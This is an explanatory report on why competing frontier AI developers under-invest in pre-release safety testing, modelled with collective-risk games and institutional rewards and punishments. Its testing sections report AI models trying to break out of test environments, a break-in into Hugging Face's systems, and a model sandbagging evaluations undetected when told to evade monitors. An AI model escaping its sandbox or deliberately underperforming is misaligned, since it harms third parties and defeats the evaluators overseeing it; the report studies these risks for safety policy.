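# Incentives for Safety Testing Before Release Among a Few Competing AI Developers

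## Safety testing before release as a shared good

Safety testing before release, or pre-deployment testing, means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour before making it available. The few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Each pays to test its own models and loses time while rivals press ahead. Much of the benefit goes to the public and even to those rivals, because a serious accident with one company's model could hurt the whole industry. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and a large literature, much of it about climate change, studies how to get people or countries to contribute to one. The same tools apply to AI developers, though imperfectly. The practical question is whether rewards, punishments or a mix of the two can keep a few competing firms testing,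 and whether rewards alone would be enough.

### What the tests involve and what they cost

A tester usually gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, while others look for bad conduct such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures. Developers then fix what they can and test again before deciding whether to release the model. They may also hold some abilities back. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones.

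OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, shows how varied safety testing can be. The company measured the model's hacking skill on automated benchmarks and had experts test it against a hardened browser and operating system. It also built a trap from the hardest tasks in an existing hacking test, to see whether a model would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs with its production safeguards off. Astra never tried it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

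Developers do much of their pre-release safety testing in-house. They also give early access to outside evaluators, including the non-profits METR and SecureBio and the company Apollo Research, and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge and are under less pressure from the launch schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two government institutes found safety problems that developers dealt with before release.

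Good tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, explained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a realistic hacking test needs serious, unpublished software flaws, and that one such flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000. Bigger tests also use more computing power. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that to let outsiders test a model, a developer has to set up secure access, agree terms with them and assign employees to oversee the work, and that the people who know how to do this may have no time to spare.

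Delay is probably the largest cost of testing and the hardest to estimate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most outside evaluations, so a nearly finished model earns nothing for about a month. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Some of that time went to repairs rather than testing, but a developer that did no testing would have had fewer repairs to make.

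How much a month's delay matters depends on the value of being first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that an early mover can lock in customers who would find it hard to switch and get first pick of scarce hardware and talent. But they concede that late movers often do better, since they can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. Where that holds, developers lose little by delaying and face less pressure to skimp on safety.

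### Private and shared benefits

A firm that pays for safety testing gets part of the benefit itself. Brundage and colleagues, who argue specifically for outside audits, list several commercial benefits. The firm catches faults before they cause costly incidents, wins over hesitant business and government customers, and has evidence to use in court. The same incentives exist in ordinary product markets, where buyers pay more for safer goods and makers of dangerous ones lose lawsuits or their good reputation. Askell and colleagues accept that companies would invest about the right amount in safety if buyers were well informed and markets worked well. But they doubt that buyers have enough information, since customers can't inspect a large neural network for safety, just as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software.

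Other benefits of safety testing also reach developers that did not fund the work. The AI Security Institute has published an open-source framework for running evaluations, which any developer can use without having paid for it. Companies would benefit similarly from methods they shared with one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that exchanging evaluation methods would keep laboratories from duplicating work, and that sharing reports of accidents and near misses would keep them from repeating one another's mistakes.

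Preventing accidents is a larger shared benefit, but a less visible one. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the kind of event that can set back an entire industry, including its safer operators. Distrust also spread from company to company after the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk in China. Even a frontier developer with excellent tests could therefore lose customers or face harsh new rules because of an accident involving a rival's model.

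Safety testing also matters to people outside the industry. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. Economists call harm to such bystanders a negative externality. A profit-seeking firm does not take this harm into account unless a court, a regulator or an angry public forces it to.

### Free riding and the collective-risk game

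Game theorists model this situation as a public-goods game, in which each player can pay towards something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. Suppose five players have one coin each, and an organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among the five. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two coins. But each coin in the pot returns only two fifths of a coin to the player who put it there, so a player who cares only about money keeps the coin, whatever the others do. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding. If all five players keep their coins, the pot stays empty and each ends up with one coin instead of two.

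A variant called the collective-risk game, in which all players risk a loss unless enough of them contribute, fits accident prevention better. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced it as a laboratory experiment. Groups of six people received money and could pay some of it into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended with less than half of the group's total endowment, all six lost their savings with a set probability. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) recounts that contributions were higher when the risk was high, but that most groups still narrowly missed the target. Narrowly missing is about the worst way to play, because members pay nearly the full amount needed and still risk losing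 their savings.

A version with a single decision is easier to analyse. In the form that Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, use, each of N players starts with an endowment B and may give up a fraction c of it. The threshold M is the number of contributors needed to avert the shared loss. If fewer than M contribute, everyone loses the endowment with probability r. The expected payoffs are:

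- for a non-contributor, B if at least M players contribute, and B(1 − r) if fewer do;
- for a contributor, the same amount minus cB.

For AI developers, B would stand for the business a firm has at stake, cB for the cost of testing (including delay), and r for the chance of an accident that ruins them all. A contributor loses cB even when the group fails. That seems right for testing, because a firm can't recover the evaluators' fees or the time lost to testing after an accident.

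### Five firms

This example has five firms, with M = 3, B = 1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5. These values are illustrative and are not estimates of real costs or dangers.

| Firms that test | Each tester expects | Each other firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | – |

A firm that picks its best response makes the choice that earns it the most given what the other four do. If none or only one of the others tests, the firm cannot bring the total up to three, so testing would cost it 0.1 and change nothing, leaving it with 0.4 instead of 0.5. If exactly two others test, the firm's choice decides the outcome for all five, and it expects 0.9 if it tests and 0.5 if it does not. If three or four others test, the danger is already averted, so the firm gets 1.0 by not testing and only 0.9 by testing.

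The outcome is therefore stable when no firm tests and when exactly three do. When none test, each firm expects 0.5, and one that started testing alone would drop to 0.4. When three test, a tester that quit would gain 0.1 by not testing but bring back the shared risk, so it would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A fourth firm has no reason to join, since it would give up 0.1 for protection it already has. No other number of testers is stable. With one, four or five, any tester would gain by quitting. With two, either tester would do better to quit and any other firm would do better to join, so what happens next depends on who moves first.

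In the game with the coins, not contributing is always best, and the only stable result is an empty pot. Here the firms can end up in a good state or a bad one, and part of the difficulty is moving from the bad state to the good one. If no firm is testing, two would have to accept a loss before a third found it worthwhile to join them. There are also ten possible trios that could do the testing, and every firm would prefer one that leaves it out.

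The five firms' combined expected payoff is 2.5 if none test, 4.7 if three test and 4.5 if all test. This simple version of the game therefore doesn't support universal testing, because the fourth and fifth testers add cost without adding any benefit. That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that three testers are enough.

Uncertainty about rivals can push a firm either way. A firm that cannot see what the others are doing should test only if it thinks the chance that exactly two of them test is above c/r, here 0.2. If it believes that each of the other four tests with probability one half, independently, that chance is 0.375 and testing pays. If it puts the probability at 0.9 each, the chance falls to about 0.05 and it does better to free-ride. At 0.1 each the chance is also about 0.05, and the firm stays out because it expects the group to fail anyway. (Many of the models in later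 sections drop this sort of calculation and assume imitation dynamics, in which players tend to copy those who earn more.)

All of this depends on firms sharing the loss. Suppose a setback hits only the careless firm, because customers leave the company whose model misbehaved and keep buying from the rest. A firm that tests then expects 0.9 and one that doesn't test expects 0.5, whatever the others do. All five firms test and none free rides, as long as the firm's own risk, r, exceeds the cost of the test, c. Real accidents probably fall somewhere in between. OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its training because of the Hugging Face break-in, which also harmed a company that had no part in the test. If a harm fell wholly on the public, with no lawsuits and no new rules to follow, r would be 0 for every firm, and none would have a financial reason to test, however bad the harm was.

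Later models differ on who bears the loss, with some spreading it across all players and others assigning it to the firm that skimped on safety. This choice largely determines how much outside pressure firms seem to need, so a finding from one kind of model does not apply to the other without further argument.

### Rewards, punishments and institutions

A reward here means a payment or advantage for developers who contribute to the shared good by testing. Brundage and colleagues propose several that would suit AI developers, such as preference in government purchasing for companies that pass an audit, or better insurance terms for businesses that build on audited models. Developers who do not test could instead face a punishment, meaning an imposed loss such as a fine or exclusion from a market.

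Either the players themselves or an institution can apply rewards and punishments. In these models, an institution is a body separate from the players that gives out rewards or punishments by a fixed rule. A regulator, an insurer or an industry association with money to spend could fill this role. Góis and colleagues give their institution an incentive budget, δ, the amount per player available for rewards or punishments. They assume that the institution exists and is funded, and acknowledge that players might behave differently if they had to decide whether to pay for it. In that case, a firm could test its own models faithfully but leave others to fund the enforcement, which is called second-order free riding.

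### Where testing departs from the game

In the game, a firm either tests or does not, but real tests vary in thoroughness. SecureBio, which checks what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release, according to NPR. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Access varies between models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists three working days for the UK institute with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three weeks for METR with OpenAI's GPT-5. miclchen used an AI model to compile the list from public documents and spot-checked it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. A firm might therefore spend only a fraction of cB and still say that it tested its model.

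Even a thorough test may miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues worry about these false negatives, which are more likely when a model notices that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. It is some comfort that Astra was following instructions, but the result means that a low score on a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than it looks. Less effective tests also give firms less reason to run them, though in the game firms still have a reason to test if the tests are good enough. If testing by three firms removed only a fraction q of the risk, testing would add 0.5q to the third tester's payoff and subtract 0.1, so it would be worthwhile for that firm only if q were above 0.2.

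The threshold M is another weakness of the model. One careless company may be enough to cause a disaster, whatever the other four do, in which case M is 5. No firm can then free ride, because every firm's testing is needed. The two stable results are that all firms test or none do, and the difficulty is getting firms to trust each other to test. Shared methods lower the threshold. If one laboratory's published test is good enough for everybody, M is closer to 1. Testing before release probably combines both situations, so no single value of M describes it well.

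The game also leaves out competition. Askell and colleagues say cooperation is easier when, among other things, a firm loses little if others fail to reciprocate and gains little by failing to reciprocate itself. In the five-firm example, both amounts equal the cost of the test, 0.1. Both could be far larger if the firms competed for customers, since a firm that skips the tests may take sales from the firms that wait. If each of the three testers lost more than 0.4 this way, even a firm whose test was decisive would do better to skip it, and the good outcome would no longer be stable.

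Finally, rewards and punishments work only if someone knows who has contributed. In a laboratory, the experimenter can see this directly. With AI developers, most of the evidence is what they choose to publish, and the reports they issue with new models can give little detail about how the testers reached their results. Brundage and colleagues warn that less cautious companies can make much the same safety claims as careful ones at lower expense, so an institution that rewarded claims would also reward the less cautious companies.

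## Models of reward and punishment when a shared loss must be averted

In the five-firm example, no firm starts testing if none of the others does, even though all five would be better off if three of them tested. Evolutionary game theory models how behaviour in a population changes over time, so researchers can use it to study how players get out of such a state. Some have compared rewards and punishments under equal budgets, and they usually recommend rewarding contributors while they are rare and punishing free riders once contributing is common.

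### How imitation dynamics work

A player who picks a best response has to know the game and guess what everyone else will do. Imitation dynamics require less of players, who only tend to copy those who earn more. Góis and colleagues use a typical model of this kind.

The model has a population of Z players, of whom k contribute. Randomly drawn groups of N players play the game. A contributor may be grouped with other contributors or with non-contributors, so the modellers calculate the average payoff of each type over all possible groups, weighting each group by its probability. The population is well-mixed, meaning every player is equally likely to meet or copy every other, so all contributors have the same average payoff and k is enough to describe the whole population.

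Next, one player compares itself with another, chosen at random, and may copy what that player does. The probability of copying is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the amount by which the other player's average payoff exceeds the first player's own. This is the Fermi function, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed from physics. The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. If β is 0, every decision is a coin toss, and if β is very large, players always copy anyone who earns more and never anyone who earns less. Góis and colleagues set β at 5. A player who meets someone earning 0.1 more then copies with probability 0.62, but a player who meets someone earning 0.1 less still copies with probability 0.38. Small differences in payoff therefore push the population only gently, and it often moves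 the wrong way.

Players also occasionally change their behaviour at random, regardless of payoffs. Góis and colleagues give this random exploration a probability of 0.01 at each step. It can represent experiments or errors. Without it, a population with no contributors would never change, because there would be no contributor to copy.

As these steps repeat, the number of contributors, k, rises or falls by one at a time. For each k, one can calculate whether the next change is more likely to be a rise or a fall, which gives the short-run direction of change. One can also calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends at each k in the long run. The average number of contributors can be a poor summary of this distribution, because a population may spend 70% of its time with hardly any contributors and most of the rest with nearly everyone contributing.

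Góis and colleagues measure success in a collective-risk game by group achievement, the average share of groups that reach the threshold. For each possible number of contributors in the population, k, they calculate the share of randomly drawn groups that would have at least M contributors. They then weight these shares by the time the population spends at each k. If 25 of 50 players contribute and groups have ten members, about 96% of groups have at least three contributors, but only 14% have at least seven. About 40 of the 50 players must contribute for 90% of groups to have at least seven.

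### First carrot, then stick

The case for switching from reward to punishment first arose in the linear public-goods game, where the benefit grows in proportion to the contributions, with no threshold. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) examines how an institution should divide a fixed budget of δ per player between rewards and punishment. In each group, contributors share the rewards equally and non-contributors share the punishment equally. The population is infinitely large, and a behaviour spreads whenever it earns more than the average.

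One of their examples has the same numbers as the coin game described earlier, in which a player who contributes loses a net 0.6 coins. If the budget is below 0.12 coins per player, neither tool gets anyone to contribute. If it is above 0.6 coins per player, either tool gets everyone to contribute.

Between those two values, rewards always get some players to contribute, even if nobody does at first, but the population settles into a mixture of contributors and free riders. Punishment can keep everyone contributing, but it cannot get contributions started when nobody contributes. With a budget of 0.2 coins per player, the equations predict that about 26% of players contribute under rewards. Under punishment, they predict that everyone ends up contributing if more than about 74% already do, and that otherwise nobody does.

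Chen and colleagues proved that the institution should always spend its whole budget on one tool. It should only reward while the share of contributors is below a certain threshold, and only punish once the share is above it. Shifting gradually does worse than switching suddenly. If a coin spent on reward adds as much to a contributor's payoff as a coin spent on punishment takes from a free rider's, the switch should come when half the population contributes. They note that punishment is often more efficient in practice, in which case the switch should come sooner. If each coin spent on punishment takes 1.5 coins from free riders, the switch in the example should come when about 38% contribute.

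The switching policy gets everyone to contribute, from any starting point, once the budget exceeds about 0.31 coins per player, roughly half of what reward or punishment would need alone. With 0.2 coins per player, the share of contributors stops at 26% because it never gets high enough for the punishments to begin.

Switching from rewards to punishment also saves money once everyone contributes, because an institution that punishes then has almost no one to punish, while one that rewards must keep paying everybody. Chen and colleagues calculated that restoring full contribution after a single player starts to free-ride costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with punishment or the switching policy.

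They got similar results when they placed 10,000 players on a grid and had them play only with their nearest neighbours. Rewards alone produced scattered clusters of contributors with free riders between them. The switching policy produced the same clusters at first, but it switched to punishment wherever contributors became common enough locally, and the clusters then grew until no free riders were left. In the runs they show, the switching policy achieved this with a budget of 0.22, and punishment alone succeeded with a budget of 0.75.

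### The start-up barrier

The collective-risk game, with its threshold, behaves differently from the linear one. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, worked out how imitation plays out in the collective-risk game without any incentives. In a large population, they show, the average payoff of contributors exceeds that of non-contributors by

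B × (r × P − c)

where P is the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 group members contribute. A contribution makes a difference only in that case. This is the same comparison that a firm in the five-firm example makes when it cannot see what its rivals are doing, except that P now depends on the share of contributors in the population instead of the firm's guess.

P is close to zero when hardly anyone or nearly everyone contributes, and it peaks in between. If the risk r is high enough, contributors therefore earn more than free riders over a middle range and less on either side of it. The lower end of that range is a start-up barrier, below which contributing dies out. Once above the barrier, the population settles at the upper end of the range, with a stable mixture of contributors and free riders.

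When groups of five are drawn from a very large population to play the five-firm game with M = 3, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the barrier is at about 24% contributors and the stable mixture is at about 76%. If r were below about 0.27, there would be no middle range, and contributing would die out from any starting point.

A smaller population can sometimes cross the barrier by chance. Santos and Pacheco calculated the long-run behaviour of 50 players in groups of six, with a threshold of three contributors. When the risk was high, random exploration and mistaken copying carried the population across the barrier, and it spent most of its time in states where contributors prevailed, regardless of where it started. They also found that smaller groups do better.

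LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied nearly the same model to AI. Their players are 100 researchers who choose whether to follow proposed norms for safe and ethical work, in groups of up to 20 that represent laboratories or university departments. Risk in their version means perceived risk. They conclude that agreements on such norms are most likely to succeed in small groups, where following the norms requires little sacrifice and people think failure is likely. They included no rewards or punishments, and researchers in a department are very different from rival companies. But their results suggest that the barrier would also exist in AI, if the shared loss works as the game assumes.

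### Reward and punishment in the collective-risk game

Góis and colleagues took the budget rule from Chen and colleagues and put it into the collective-risk game. Each group has a budget of Nδ. A share w of this goes to contributors and the remaining 1 − w to punishing non-contributors. In a group with j contributors:

- a contributor gets the ordinary payoff plus awNδ/j;
- a non-contributor gets the ordinary payoff minus b(1 − w)Nδ/(N − j).

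The ordinary payoffs are those of the collective-risk game given earlier. Reward has efficiency a and punishment has efficiency b, and both are 1 in the main results. The policy is pure reward when w is 1 and pure punishment when w is 0.

Their population has 50 players, in groups of ten. Each player starts with 1, and contributing costs 0.1. The incentive budget is 0.025 per player, or 0.25 per group, enough to cover the costs of two and a half contributors. For thresholds of three and seven, and across the whole range of risks, they compared group achievement under four policies: no incentives, pure reward, pure punishment, and a switch from reward to punishment when half the population contributes.

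All three incentive policies did better than no incentives. Rewards worked better than punishment when the risk was low and worse when it was high. With a threshold of three contributors, rewards accounted for most of the improvement, and punishment did slightly better only at very high risk. With a threshold of seven, the two were closer, and punishment did somewhat better. The switching policy gave the best results, though at the threshold of three it was barely better than rewards alone. Góis and colleagues judge that a combination was necessary when the threshold was seven and the risk was low.

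The shares of successful groups given earlier probably explain much of this. Rewards can get a moderate number of players to contribute. If half the players do, nearly every group that needs three contributors gets them, but hardly any group that needs seven does. Reaching seven takes a higher level of contribution than rewards on this budget sustain.

In one case, with a threshold of five and a risk of 0.5, rewards and punishment had similar effects when the budget was very small. With a larger budget, rewards removed the start-up barrier, and the population spent most of its time with an intermediate number of contributors. Punishment left the barrier about where it was, and the population spent its time at the two extremes of contribution, mostly the low one. When it did cross the barrier, it settled at a higher level of contribution than rewards could reach.

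### Why the order matters

This is mostly because the budgets are fixed. Each reward is larger when few players share the reward budget, and each punishment is larger when few players are left to punish. For example, in a group of ten with the budget of 0.25 that Góis and colleagues use, each player chooses whether to contribute at a cost of 0.1.

| Contributors among the other nine | Reward for contributing | Penalty for not contributing |
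|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

A group's first contributor collects the whole reward pot and a lone free rider takes the whole penalty, and either amount exceeds the 0.1 cost of contributing. At intermediate numbers of contributors, neither incentive covers that cost, and players contribute only because they may bring the group up to the threshold. The reward and penalty columns mirror each other and cross between four and five contributors, which is why, when the two tools are equally efficient, the switch from reward to punishment should come when half the group contributes.

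The figures below show the effect on the whole population in the five-firm game. They again assume a very large population, with the same budget of 0.025 per player and no random exploration. The barrier is the share of contributors above which contributing spreads.

| Policy | Barrier, r = 0.5 | Settles at, r = 0.5 | Barrier, r = 0.2 | Settles at, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 24% | 76% | cannot start | 0% |
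| Reward only | none | 81% | none | 65% |
| Punishment only | 19% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Reward, then punishment | none | 100% | none | 100% |

At the lower risk, punishment fails to establish contribution in a population that starts without contributors, because each free rider loses only about 0.025 while a contributor gives up 0.1. Rewards bring the same population to 65% contributors, and about three in four groups then reach the threshold of three contributors. At the higher risk the barrier is lower, so chance is more likely to carry the population over it, and the level of contribution at which the population then settles matters more. Góis and colleagues found this pattern in their population of 50.

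The same reasoning explains their result on badly timed switches from reward to punishment. With a threshold of three and a low risk, switching too late did significantly less harm than switching too early. An institution that rewards for too long spreads its money thinly over many contributors and gives up some further gains, whereas one that punishes too soon spreads its penalties thinly over many free riders, and the population may return to having no contributors. At high risk, switching too early did slightly less harm. Góis and colleagues conclude that an institution that cannot count contributors precisely should keep rewarding for longer.

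The best moment to switch depends mainly on how efficient the two tools are. The threshold and the risk strongly affect whether groups succeed, but they do not affect when to switch, because the institution in the model pays out its budget by head count, regardless of how far a group is from its target. Góis and colleagues suggest that future versions could tie the incentives to the shortfall.

For AI developers, a fixed reward pot could be a prize fund, or a set amount of government business divided among the companies that test. A fixed punishment pot is harder to find, because fines don't usually shrink when more companies break the rules. The nearest equivalent is probably a regulator with a small staff, which pursues each offender less thoroughly when there are more of them. Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the incentive per recipient was not inversely proportional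 to the number of recipients, and their comparison of the policies gave much the same results.

### Fixed payments and the total bill

An institution could instead promise a fixed payment to each contributor, or a fixed fine for each free rider. The incentive then has the same strength however many players contribute, but the institution's total cost varies. Duong, Durbac and Han (2022), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, studied this in linear games. Suppose j players in a population of N contribute, each incentive has to change a payoff by θ, and each unit spent changes a payoff by a through reward or b through punishment. Rewarding every contributor then costs jθ/a, and punishing every free rider costs (N − j)θ/b. Either policy widens the payoff gap between contributors and free riders by θ, so the population behaves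 the same way under both, and the institution can choose the cheaper one at each step. They prove that this never costs more than using one tool throughout.

When reward and punishment are equally efficient, reward costs less if fewer than half of the players contribute, and punishment costs less if more than half do. Chen and colleagues derived the same rule in a different way. Suppose that 5 players in a population of 50 contribute and that each incentive is worth 0.1. Rewarding the contributors then costs 0.5, and punishing the others costs 4.5. With 45 contributors, rewards cost 4.5 and punishments 0.5. Using one tool throughout would be best for an institution only if that tool were at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, where N is the population size, or 49 times in this example.

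In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games and collective risk games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) later extended the analysis to the collective-risk game, with 20 players in groups of five and a threshold of two. When players respond strongly to payoffs, the institution's total cost rises with the size of the individual incentive, then falls, then rises again. A somewhat larger incentive can therefore cost less in total than a smaller one. They attribute the fall to many players switching to contributing once the incentive is large enough. The fall was more pronounced when the risk was higher.

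The cheapest way to get players to contribute may not leave them best off. A reward of one unit only moves that unit from the institution to a player, whereas punishment takes one unit from the institution and another from the free rider. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, define welfare as the players' total payoff minus what the institution spends. In linear games, they find that the incentives that maximise welfare differ systematically from those that minimise cost or maximise cooperation. Their total covers only the time before the population becomes all contributors or all free riders, so it leaves out the lasting benefit of a population that has settled on contributing.

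Group achievement has a related weakness, since it measures how many groups succeed but not the cost of success. In the five-firm example, a punishment that gets all five to test would score very well on this measure, but the firms would be slightly worse off collectively than when only three tested. If M is uncertain, the two extra tests may be useful as insurance, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

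### What the models assume

All these results assume the institution is already funded. Chen and colleagues found that the outcome stays the same if every player pays an equal share of the budget, because a charge on everyone gives nobody a reason to change. But when players can choose whether to pay, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, second-order free riders generally do better than contributors who also pay for the incentives.

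The institution needs to see who contributed in each group and know how many contribute in the population, so that it can time the switch. Góis and colleagues assume that it sees individual contributions without error. Chen and colleagues allowed for errors by both players and institutions, and their main results still held. Deception is a worse problem than honest error. Suppose that two members of a group of ten run real safety tests, while three others run token ones and claim the reward. Each of the five gets 0.05 from the pot of 0.25, whereas the two real testers alone would have got 0.125 each. Real testing costs 0.1, so the false claims push the reward below the cost of testing.

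Most of these models fix risk and cost, but both may change as more players contribute. A run of years without accidents could persuade firms that the danger was exaggerated, and shared methods could make testing cheaper. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models how the level of cooperation, the risk and the cost affect one another. Cooperation can emerge and last in this model, but a state with no contributors, maximum risk and the highest cost is also stable. A start-up problem therefore remains, though the paper does not test the switching rule.

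These models assume that players copy each other and do not plan, which is probably the assumption that fits AI developers least well. A frontier developer can read a draft law and prepare for a penalty before anyone has paid it. In the models, a penalty has no effect until it lowers someone's payoff, so the models may understate the early effect of an announced punishment. They also leave out promises. For example, three of the five firms could agree to begin testing together, which would take the group over the threshold in one step.

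*Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) models a game that lasts five rounds on average, in which some free riders pay to observe the early rounds. They start contributing if the risk exceeds what they will tolerate and the group is short of its target. Contributions stayed high when these players acted in time, but if they waited until the fifth round, the population could end up with no unconditional contributors, depending on its initial mix of strategies.

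Finally, the model divides a population of 50 into groups of ten, whereas an industry of about five firms is a single group in which one firm's decision changes the share of contributors by 20 percentage points. With five firms, the institution could not switch at exactly half and would have to choose between two firms and three. With M = 3, the advice to err on the late side would mean rewarding until the third firm tests.

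## Models that ask whether rewards alone are enough

In the model by Góis and colleagues, the institution had a guaranteed budget and did best by rewarding contributors first and punishing free riders later. The best theoretical case for rewards alone comes from *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which instead leaves it to the players to pay for the institution. In that model, pure reward does better than punishment or any mixture of the two. However, this result depends on generous payouts, and other models suggest that the advantage of pure reward would be much smaller if money were tight.

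### A fund that the players run

In the collective-risk game, 100 players are randomly drawn into groups of four. Each player starts with 1, and contributing costs 0.1. The threshold is three contributors, and a group that falls short loses everything with probability 0.2. Besides contributors and free riders, there are executors, who contribute and also pay 0.03 towards an institution for the group. One executor is enough to create the institution, and a group with none has no incentives.

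The institution has an incentive of 0.3 for each player, and a weight α divides it between reward and punishment. Every contributor, including executors, gets 0.3 if α is 1, and every free rider loses 0.3 if α is 0. Players copy one another's strategies by the Fermi rule and occasionally switch at random.

In the long run, 99.87% of groups reached the target under pure reward, compared with 56.60% under pure punishment. Group achievement rose quickly as α increased from zero and then levelled off, so mixtures with a fair amount of reward did almost as well as pure reward. The ranking held at other levels of risk, for a broad range of contribution costs, and when players switched at random more often, until they did so often enough that incentives hardly mattered.

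### Why rewards keep the fund going

Sun and colleagues suggest that rewards may win because executors receive a share of them, whereas executors who punish only lose payoff. They leave this explanation for later work to verify, but the payoffs from their formulas support it.

| Player | Pure reward | Pure punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Lone executor among three free riders | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Free rider in that group | 0.80 | 0.50 |
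| Free rider in a group with no contributors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Executor in a group where all contribute | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Contributor in that group | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Contributor where all contribute but none is an executor | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An executor that appears in a population of free riders earns 0.97 under rewards while everyone else earns 0.80, so others tend to copy it. Under punishment, the executor earns only 0.67. It reduces the payoff of free riders in its own group to 0.50, but most free riders are in other groups and still earn 0.80.

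Rewards also limit the temptation to let somebody else pay the fee. A contributor saves 0.03 by not being an executor, but misses a reward of 0.3 if nobody else in the group is one. Paying the fee is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the group has no other executor is above 10%. In a very large population without free riders, executors and other contributors earn the same when about 54% of players are executors, and about 95% of groups then have an institution. Under punishment, paying the fee brings no benefit once everybody contributes, because there is nobody left to punish. Executors and their fines gradually disappear, and free riders can return.

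This advantage depends on keeping the incentives within the group. When Sun and colleagues replaced the group funds with a single institution for the whole population, only 0.07% of groups succeeded, whether the institution used rewards or punishment.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that punishment is better at keeping contributions high, because the two models make different assumptions. Góis and colleagues assume an institution that cannot run out of supporters and has a fixed budget, so the penalty for each free rider is heavy when few remain. In the model by Sun and colleagues, the institution survives only if paying for it is worthwhile, and part of each payout goes to the players who paid. The total payout also has no limit, so rewards do not shrink as more players earn them.

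### Putting a limit on the payouts

Without the limit, the fund can pay out far more than it takes in. If all four members of a group contribute and one is an executor, the fund takes in 0.03 and pays out 1.2, forty times as much. With four executors, it still pays out ten times what it takes in. Sun and colleagues do not say where the rest comes from. Each reward is also three times the cost of contributing, so it is not very surprising that players contribute.

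Suppose instead that the fund's total payout to each group were capped and paid in equal shares of at most 0.3. Contributing and paying the fee together cost 0.13, so a lone executor among free riders would gain only if the cap were above 0.13. For executors to earn more than free riders when everyone else contributes, each of the four shares would have to exceed 0.13, so the cap would have to be above 0.52. That is less than half of the 1.2 in the original model, so the result could still hold under a moderate cap. But the budget that Góis and colleagues use, 0.025 per player, comes to 0.1 for a group of four, and a lone executor would then lose money.

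*Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) derives a similar condition for a fund that pays out a fixed multiple of what its members put in. A lone funder among free riders gains only if the fund's net return on the fee is greater than the cost of contributing. With a fee of 0.03 and a contribution cost of 0.1, the fund would have to pay out more than 4.3 times what it takes in.

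Sun and colleagues also tried a fund of this kind, with multipliers such as 2 and 3. Pure reward was still the best policy, but it improved on having no incentives by much less than in the main version. In one comparison with a multiplier of 2, hardly any groups succeeded under any policy.

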